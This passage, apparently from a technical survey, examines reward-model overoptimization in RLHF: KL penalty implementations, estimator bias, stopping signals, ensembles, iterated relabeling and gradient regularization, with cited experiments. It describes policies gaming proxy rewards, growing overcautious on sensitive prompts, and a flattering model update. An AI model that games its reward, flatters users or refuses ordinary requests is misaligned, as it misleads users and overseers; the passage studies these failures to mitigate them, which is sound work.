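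Sampling noise has a different effect. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses, and the random errors move the policy in directions that do not improve the reward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, simulated this drift with 100 possible responses and found that updates that averaged to zero still increased KL over time. A penalty keeps pulling the policy back from this drift, while early stopping only limits how long it accumulates. This may partly explain why the 2022 penalized runs gained more proxy reward per nat of KL. Tang and Munos saw a similar pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems. With a larger β, the model reached the same training reward at a lower KL.

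A penalized run also needs more steps to reach a given KL. In the idealized model with β = 1, s takes about 3 units of time to reach 0.95, more than three times as long as without a penalty. The extra steps make no difference in the model, because the path is fixed. In real training they may matter, as Gao and colleagues guessed, because they give the policy more chances to sample and learn from a rare response that exploits the reward model.

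PPO's clipping also departs from the idealized model. In that model, restraining each step changes only the speed of training, because every natural-gradient step already balances reward against KL from the previous policy. Real clipping is cruder and may also change the path the policy takes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) mentions this built-in restraint when it concludes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL. That conclusion is based on existing experiments, so it is not independent evidence.

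### How training code applies the penalty

Programs that use the same β can train toward different policies because they can implement the penalty differently. PPO implementations typically use the older method, which subtracts the penalty from the reward. In this method, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss, as a separate term that the software differentiates directly.

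Programs also use different formulas to estimate KL from a sampled response. John Schulman, a co-author of the PPO paper and the 2022 experiment, compared three in a blog post, and researchers now call them k1, k2 and k3:

- k1 = log(π/π_ref)
- k2 = ½ [log(π/π_ref)]²
- k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. k3 normally has the same average, because π_ref/π averages 1 over those responses. It is never negative and usually varies less. In the earlier example, where training moved the probabilities of two responses from 50% each to 90% and 10%, k1 is 0.59 for the first response and −1.61 for the second, while k3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the new probabilities, both average 0.37 nats. The average of k2 generally differs from the KL divergence.

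An accurate estimate of KL can still have an inaccurate gradient. A change to the policy affects KL by changing both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. When the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates the formula for the responses already sampled and misses the effect of their changing frequency.

Tang and Munos worked out the consequences. For k1 in the loss, the remaining part of the gradient averages to zero, so the term adds noise and does not penalize KL at all. For k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of KL in the reverse direction, averaged over the reference policy's responses. The best policy is then no longer the exponential formula but

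π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example with β = 1, this policy gives the exploiting response a probability of 0.47, compared with 0.06 for the correct penalty. Its gold reward is −0.38, compared with 0.14. Reverse KL does little to discourage the exploiting response, because the reference policy rarely produces it.

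In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in terms of how strongly the penalty pulls on a response. With the correct gradient, the pull grows with the response's log ratio, without limit. With k3 in the loss, it never exceeds 1 (before multiplying by β). When the exploiting response is 47 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the correct pull is 3.8 and the pull from k3 is 0.98. The paper also proves that, if the responses come from the current policy, k2 in the loss gives the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of KL.

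Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured the practical effects in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with β between 0.05 and 1. They compared k1 and k3 in both positions.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
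| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher with it on math tests and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. Llama scored on average 16% and 4% higher. The experiment shows that the implementation matters, but it does not measure overoptimization of a learned reward model because a program checked the answers.

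The difference probably matters most when the policy has moved far from the reference policy. Tang and Munos found that k3 in the loss and a correct gradient produced similar reward-KL curves in their 8-billion-parameter run, where KL stayed low. They saw a large difference when they used the KL gradient to make an 8-billion-parameter model imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a much larger divergence. Studies of overoptimization deliberately train to high KL, so the choice of estimator could affect their results.

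The learning rate and the number of updates per batch can also change the penalty. Many programs generate a large batch of responses and then update the policy several times, so the later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. PPO's usual method corrects for this by reweighting the responses, and the correction covers a penalty in the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that programs with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this correction. The resulting bias depends on how outdated the responses become, which both settings affect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that k2 in the loss also becomes biased in this situation, though generally less than k1 or k3.

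These details give some support to Gao and colleagues' warning that their result might depend on hyperparameters. The learning rate and batch size affect how much random drift the penalty has to counteract, and the length of training determines whether a penalized run reaches its optimum. The bias in k3 is unlikely to explain the 2022 result, because Gao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward and worked in the InstructGPT setting, which used the log ratio. But a later experiment that uses GRPO with k3 in the loss tests a different penalty, which restrains the policy less on the responses whose probability has risen most.

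## How to decide when to stop

In a synthetic experiment, a researcher can read the best stopping point off the graph of gold reward. A developer training a real system has no such graph and has to infer the peak from something easier to measure. The proxy reward does not reveal the peak, because it keeps rising afterward. But the developer does not need to find the peak exactly. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping at half or twice the KL of the peak loses less than a tenth of the gain in gold reward.

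### Signals that do not require gold reward

The closest equivalent of a test set is a second reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They trained policies against models from one half and scored them with models from the other. The reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and in every case the two scores agreed early in training but the held-out model later gave the lower score. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model.

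The point where the held-out score stops rising is a better signal to stop than a gap between the proxy and held-out scores alone. If the proxy's errors are random noise, part of every gain in proxy reward is noise, so the gap widens even while the policy is improving.

A held-out model can detect errors that come from only one half of the data, such as a chance pattern in the labels, but it misses errors that come from both halves. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, their reward models strongly preferred a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors to one that admitted not knowing. If models from both halves favor confident, well-written answers, a policy that learns to give such answers when it doesn't know will gain on both scores. Splitting the data also halves the number of comparisons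 used to train the proxy, which makes it easier to overoptimize.

An average score can hide overoptimization on one kind of prompt. Earlier in the same project, many policies answered every remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for example by urging users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, but were still well within the usual range on ordinary requests. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while probably undertraining for helpfulness. No single stopping point would have suited both, and they partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. Comparing the policy's scores with those in the comparison data, separately for each kind of prompt, requires no new labels.

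Asking people to compare saved copies of the policy is the most direct check, but it is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues did this for their final models and converted both the people's choices and the reward model's scores into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The ratings based on people's choices rose during training, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas in the human tests the policies wrote every reply. When the reward model scored the conversations from the human tests, a significant part of the shortfall disappeared. A developer who mistook the whole shortfall for overoptimization might stop training too soon. Human judges also miss faults that please them, as when users in OpenAI's trials preferred the flattering GPT-4o update.

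Automatic evaluations are a cheaper substitute. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler for shared training platforms that stops a run when its scores on separate evaluations indicate overoptimization. In a simulated mix of healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of its stops were correct, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. *EvalStop* also tested two simpler rules, stopping every run at a fixed point in training and stopping when the loss leveled off. One stopped far too many healthy runs, and the other caught only about half as many overoptimized runs as the scheduler did. Because the runs were simulated, these figures do not establish how reliably evaluation scores fall when a real policy overoptimizes.

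A fixed KL budget needs no judgments during training, since the software can compute the log ratio for each sampled response. But the developer has to calibrate the budget on earlier runs with measured quality. Gao and colleagues' results imply that the calibration does not carry over to a reward model of a different size or to another optimization method. Retraining the reward model can also change the right budget. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, policies trained against the first reward model fell to negative gold rewards beyond a KL of about 200 nats, while policies trained against later reward models still had positive gold rewards at similar KL.

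The length of training can matter much more than the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001, and KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Disagreement among reward models is another possible signal. A developer can train several reward models with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The models should give similar scores to responses like those in the training data and more varied scores to unfamiliar ones. The developer would stop training when the average spread of scores on the policy's responses rises well above the spread on the reference policy's. This signal detects unfamiliar responses, including good ones, but it misses any error that all the models share. Researchers have mainly used such ensembles to make the training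 reward more conservative.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a single reward model to detect unfamiliar responses. They train it to compress each response into a representation that keeps only information relevant to preferences. In that representation, they measure how far each of the policy's responses lies from the reference policy's responses, relative to the spread of the reference responses in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a share of outliers well above 1% is a warning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers. The method would miss an exploit whose representation resembles that of an ordinary response.

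### A stopping rule with a worst-case guarantee

None of these signals guarantees that training will stop before gold reward falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule with this guarantee for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. The corners of the shape are policies that never choose at random.

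A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of each action's frequency times its reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in the space of these frequencies that increases the reward fastest. The angle θ between the directions for the proxy and the gold reward measures the proxy's error. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, this also increases gold reward. Eventually the path reaches a side of the shape and turns to follow it in the direction that most increases proxy reward. Gold reward may fall along this new direction, or it may keep rising. Each further side turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so overoptimization becomes more likely as training continues, though it does not always occur.

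The stopping rule follows from these angles. Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. Each unit of distance then gains cos φ times as much proxy reward as it would if the path ran straight in the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the gold reward's direction lies a further θ away, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. Gold reward can fall only if this total exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as

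proxy reward gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the highest possible rate.

Training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of its maximum if θ is 10°, 50% if θ is 30°, and 87% if θ is 60°.

Up to this point, the gold reward cannot have fallen if its direction is within θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case, provided the path turns steadily away from the proxy's direction as described.

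The guarantee depends on knowing an upper limit for θ. Training stops earlier than necessary if the limit is too high, and the policy may overoptimize as badly as it would without the rule if the limit is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data and the learning method, or directly from expert judgments of the true reward. Instead of locating the peak, the developer must know how wrong the proxy could be, which may be just as hard.

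The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff to avoid, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the gold reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed the policies that result from optimizing the proxy with different strengths and treated these as successive points on a training path, rather than stopping actual training runs. They varied the strength either by changing the size of a bonus for random choices or by changing how strongly the policy favored actions with a higher proxy value. The rule performed about equally well with both methods.

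Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But it often stopped too early. Compared with optimizing the proxy fully, it lost an average of 10% of gold reward in the random environments, about 30% in one set of grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. Losses varied a lot from case to case, and half the cases in the random environments lost almost nothing.

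Much of this loss comes from cases that would never have overoptimized, which were the majority. In the cases that did overoptimize without the rule, it saved more reward on average than it gave up only when gold reward would have fallen by more than about a fifth of its full range. That threshold comes from a line fitted to these cases, which vary widely. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding overoptimization is essential.

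The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. A developer would have to estimate distances between policies over an enormous number of responses. The geometry also leaves out how likely each response is under the reference policy, which a rule for language models would need to take into account. In the three-response example above, θ is 120°, so under the geometry gold reward should fall immediately. In the KL-based model of training, gold reward rose at first because the exploiting response started at a probability of 1% and training multiplied that small number.

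### How the KL budget depends on the amount of preference data

More preference data should make the proxy more accurate and so justify a larger KL budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much larger. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they conclude that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

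Once the KL budget K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more KL brings no further gain. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

The result comes from a simplified model in which alignment means selecting good responses. The model has a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy uses the results of M comparisons to pick a suitable response. The reference policy picks one without reward information, so its expected gold reward is the average.

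One upper bound comes from the KL budget. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times a response's reward above the average, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the tightest bound, at t = √(2K)/σ, is a gain of σ√(2K).

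The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those earns only the average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses. The best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log n) in expectation, and allowing for the varying number of suitable responses gives

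gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the bounds meet at a KL budget of 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large.

The bounds explain why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the model, an ideal proxy gives the average score to every response that nobody compared, so excess KL neither raises nor lowers gold reward. Overoptimization requires a proxy that scores some unfamiliar responses too highly, as real reward models do.

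The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential formula for the penalized optimum.

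The peak gold reward was nearly linear in √log M. With noiseless labels, a straight line explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes. With about a third of the labels flipped at random, it explained 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies.

These fits are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well with noiseless labels (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992) and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were noiseless. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice about the budget depends mainly on the theory.

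The selection model leaves out much of what a reward model does. It assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about any others. In the experiment, every test prompt was new, so all of the gain came from generalizing to responses outside the comparisons. The selection model represents this ability to generalize only through p. It also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but on the four prompts examined they were not, and the tail of bad responses was longer than the tail of good ones.

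Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and their budget in nats would not suit PPO, which uses far more KL for the same improvement. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the first reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons, for which the formula with p = 1 gives a budget of 7.6 nats, but the PPO policies trained against that model did not collapse until about 200 nats. At most, the budget's slow growth with M might carry over to PPO.

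### Stopping to relabel and retrain

A developer who has reached the limit of one reward model can stop, have people compare the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on those comparisons, and resume training the policy against this new proxy. Karwowski and colleagues outline a version in which their stopping rule determines when to request a better proxy. They prove that this version reaches the best policy for the gold reward if repeated requests reduce the proxy's error toward zero.

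Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance of d, the square root of KL, in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same law from its own starting point, it gains

(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k gives the total:

d(a − b log d + b log k).

A single run over the same distance gains d(a − b log d), so relabeling adds b × d × log k. With the invented values used earlier, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a single run to 20 nats gains 0.90, while four rounds over the same distance would gain 2.14. Relabeling does not change the term containing a, so it would not help with the noise-like errors that the researchers associate with a.

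The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, even though KL divergences do not. In the example, each of the four rounds covers a quarter of the total distance, so four rounds of 1.25 nats each take the policy 20 nats from its starting point. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL grew during their runs.

The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. If it did, and each round continued to its own peak, every round would gain as much as the first and the total gain would grow without limit. With very short rounds, all the gain would come from the start of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail after some number of rounds and left finding that number to later research.

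There is some evidence that a and b do change. Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of their best policies' responses, added them to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Their final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for responses from the original models, 70% for responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% for responses from the newer policies. The better response became harder to identify as responses improved, so a later reward model may be less accurate on the responses it has to score in its round.

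Relabeling still helped. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data and another on the same number drawn equally from the three sources. People clearly preferred the second policy. Because both policies had the same amount of data and the same training settings, the benefit came from collecting comparisons on better responses.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* repeated the process for four rounds, each time collecting 1,000 new comparisons from the gold model and training a policy with 410 million parameters. The best method trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy every round. The gold–KL frontier rose with each round, but most of the gains came by the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Part of the improvement came from the growing dataset,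 but training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also gave much better results than the first round, which agrees with the controlled test by Bai and colleagues.

The diminishing gains look compatible with the predicted log k, which rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But they are not a real test of the formula, because the best method restarted the policy each round, while the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last.

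When the researchers did continue from the previous policy, the results were much worse. Every round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, even if gold reward had already peaked. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had also become less varied, which limited later rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's starting point gave steady improvement, but some badly overoptimized runs still failed to recover. A developer who wants to build on the previous policy therefore needs a reliable stopping signal in every round, because a new reward model may not undo the damage from the previous round.

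## Tests of KL penalties from 2023 to 2026

In their 2022 sweep, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold–KL frontier, but they tested only one policy, one proxy and one training algorithm. Later researchers tested penalties with other reward models, algorithms and tasks. Most compared policies at the end of training or at their best point, and few compared gold reward at equal KL. Their results show that training with a penalty often produces a better policy than training without it, but it is harder to tell whether early stopping could have done as well.

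### Ensembles with and without a penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies in the main runs 44 million. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels in some versions of the experiment. PPO runs normally lasted 3,000 steps.

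With a single proxy reward model and noisy labels, the KL penalty weight β had to be 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. The final gold reward was highest at β = 0.01, although the policy still overoptimized. A developer who strengthens the penalty until gold reward no longer falls may therefore keep the policy well short of its peak gold reward.

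The researchers then replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score a response 2 and the fifth wrongly scores it 7. The average is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the average minus half the variance is 1. The variance rule is a form of pessimism, which lowers a response's estimated reward in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is.

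Without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance, and gold reward stayed near its peak when the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps. With noisy labels, the final policies from the variance rule beat those from single proxy reward models on 63% of prompts.

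The small penalty clearly helped, but perhaps only by stopping the policy sooner. The researchers plotted gold reward against KL for single proxies at several penalty weights, but did not discuss whether the curves overlapped. They also estimated KL with the biased k2 formula, so their KL values cannot be compared with those from 2022.

One of their examples shows a limit of the ensembles. When a prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy named Seattle-Tacoma and kept repeating, in nearly the same words, that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance rule did not repeat itself, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when the real airport is less than 20 miles to the south.

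Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward-model ensembles on human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. They disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected as best, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

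Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to convergence at each of several penalty weights, instead of saving copies of the policy during one run. They reasoned that a policy partway through training may have less reward than the best policy at the same KL. This is true of proxy reward, but in the 2022 sweep the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models with one another, so their experiment does not show whether converged policies are better than early-stopped ones.

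It does show that a weak penalty fails even at convergence. At low β, the score from a larger reward model fell while the training objective kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles built from different pretraining runs. Those ensembles also achieved higher reward at the same KL, while β determined how high the policy's KL went. A general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did, probably because reward models trained on the same comparisons share some errors.

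Agreement among the reward models on how to rank the policy's responses also fell during training, and it fell most at low β. The penalty therefore kept the policy closer to responses on which the reward models agreed, which was one of Stiennon and colleagues' reasons for using it. Stopping training earlier might have had the same effect.

Ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% during training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency with a source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this finding. It proves that growing an ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy converges to the one best suited to the members' average, including any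 bias they share.

### Minimizing KL for a target reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) first found the proxy reward at which quality peaked, which they call the proxy point. They then trained the policy to reach that reward with as little KL divergence from the reference policy as possible, instead of maximizing reward with a KL penalty.

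With one proxy and a target reward of θ, training maximizes

−KL(π‖π_ref) + μ(E[r(x, y)] − θ).

The multiplier μ rises when the reward is below the target and falls when it is above. For a fixed positive μ, dividing the objective by μ gives E[r(x, y)] − (1/μ) KL(π‖π_ref) − θ. Since θ is constant, this is equivalent to the ordinary penalized objective with β = 1/μ. With a single reward, the method is therefore a KL penalty whose weight is adjusted until the policy reaches the target. In the idealized model of training, it ends at a point that early stopping could also reach.

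The method is more flexible when there are several rewards, because each has its own multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the reply matched a person's actual reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They scored quality by averaging other automatic measures of the text, including its diversity. Training on either reward alone without a penalty raised quality and then lowered it. The pair of reward values that gave the highest quality differed from the pair at which quality peaked when each reward was used alone, apparently because the rewards were correlated.

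Two constrained versions produced better policies than PPO with an adaptive KL penalty. Each approach had ten preliminary runs to choose its settings. The version that held both rewards at their targets was also more stable than penalized PPO when training lasted three times as long. Raising the targets by 10% lowered quality because the policy optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful. Lowering them by 10% made quality level off too soon.

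Much of the improvement probably comes from balancing the two rewards, which a KL penalty does not do because it only limits how far the policy moves. The study therefore gives less reason to expect a benefit with a single reward model. A developer would also have to measure quality to find the proxy points, and could use the same measurements to decide when to stop training. The researchers' later variant searches for the proxy points within a single training run, but it still needs these measurements.

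### Moving the reference policy during training

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a strict equivalence. Its first experiments used TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task studied by Stiennon and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the preference data and scored the results. The researchers trained four policies with a simplified version of GRPO, using either a fixed KL penalty or reference resets, in which the current policy becomes the new reference policy every 200 updates.

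The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed KL penalty | Penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets substantially improved three of the four policies but did not help Qwen 1.5B. Pythia 1B with resets did better than Pythia 2.8B without them. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed weights tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the gold reward achieved with resets.

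In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from normalization. After k rounds the total factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single run with penalty weight β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.06.

These two settings gave similar proxy rewards, but gold reward was much higher with resets. Keeping the original reference policy and lowering the KL weight to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds worked better than a fixed weight, but not as well as resets.

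These results conflict with the idealized model of training, in which all three methods follow the same path. They show that changing the reference policy can raise gold reward in a way that changing β does not. They do not show that a fixed penalty is better than early stopping, because the researchers did not report an unpenalized run on this task.

How the software applies the penalty may explain part of the advantage. The researchers used TRL, a widely used training library whose standard GRPO penalty puts k3 in the loss. The gradient of this penalty is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so it does little to restrain a rare exploiting response. Resets should reduce this problem, because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to its reference.

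In the earlier three-response example, a single run to convergence with k3 in the loss and β = 1 ends at a gold reward of −0.38. Five rounds with β = 5 and a reset after each round end at 0.12, close to the 0.14 that the correct penalty gives. But the resets also lower the proxy reward in this example, from 1.02 to 0.38, whereas the proxy rewards in the experiment were similar, so the choice of estimator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

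### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by leading the policy to flatter maxima of the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy's parameters lower the reward less. In their Pythia 1B run, the reward rose quickly after each reset and the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, became large. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank and the maximum became flatter. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own responses, as judged by the gold model, so the next round began with a more reliable proxy.

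The theoretical argument concerns pairs of nearly identical responses. If two such responses deserve almost the same reward and the proxy scores them very differently, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the true rewards differ by at most 0.5 points but the proxy's scores differ by more than 2. The true probability that a person prefers the response with the higher proxy score is then at most 62%, while the proxy predicts more than 88%. The researchers prove that the reward model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

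2 × (σ(2) − σ(0.5))² × p ≈ 0.13p,

where p is the share of such pairs among pairs of the policy's responses. They also show that such pairs are less likely at a flatter maximum. This last step treats a response as a point in a continuous space, with normally distributed variation around an average response. Text does not fit that description, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

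Gradient regularization favors flat maxima directly, by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. For each update, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again using the same responses. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update toward flatter regions. In one math experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses. The method does not use a reference policy, so it does not directly limit how far the policy moves.

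Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat reward maximum can still be wrong. For example, a reward model might give high scores to all long answers. Small changes to a policy that writes long answers would then hardly affect its reward, so gradient regularization could make overoptimization worse, and monitoring the gradient would not reveal the problem. They did not observe this, but all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models preferred lists and long summaries, and these preferences may be errors of this kind.

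### Comparing early-stopped runs

A second set of experiments compared training with and without the penalty. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 policies on instructions from AlpacaFarm, using reward models built from the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policies' responses to new prompts against reference responses.

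| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Policies trained with a KL penalty had higher win rates than unpenalized policies stopped at the right time, by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points at the three model sizes. This suggests that the penalty does more than stop training earlier. Even with early stopping, the unpenalized 0.5B policy was no better than before training.

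The training algorithm may explain why this result differs from the 2022 result. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping restrained even their unpenalized runs. Ackermann and colleagues updated the policy only once on each batch of responses. Clipping has no effect on the first update, because the policy has not yet moved from the one that generated the batch. An explicit penalty may be more useful when the algorithm has no such restraint.

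The result counts against a strict equivalence, but a higher best win rate does not establish a higher gold–KL frontier. The researchers did not report KL for these runs, so the penalized and unpenalized policies cannot be compared at equal KL. Even if the two methods had exactly the same curve, and therefore equal true peaks, a fast, unpenalized run could pass its peak between two evaluations, while a slower penalized run would give the researchers more chances to stop near it. The penalty would then produce a better selected policy without raising the curve.

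Win rate also differs from average gold reward. A policy that beats the reference response by 0.1 points on 60% of prompts and loses by 1 point on the other 40% has a win rate of 60%, but its average reward is 0.34 points below the reference's. A penalty could raise the win rate by spreading the same total improvement over more prompts.

Chance and tuning add further uncertainty. The researchers chose the best of five penalty weights for the 0.5B and 1.5B policies and the best of two for the 3B policy. The unpenalized runs had no weight to tune, so they had fewer chances of a lucky result. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5B policy with new reward models, the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a much wider spread than the penalty's 5.9-point benefit. The benefit is probably real, because the results agree across three policy sizes, but how large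 it is remains uncertain.

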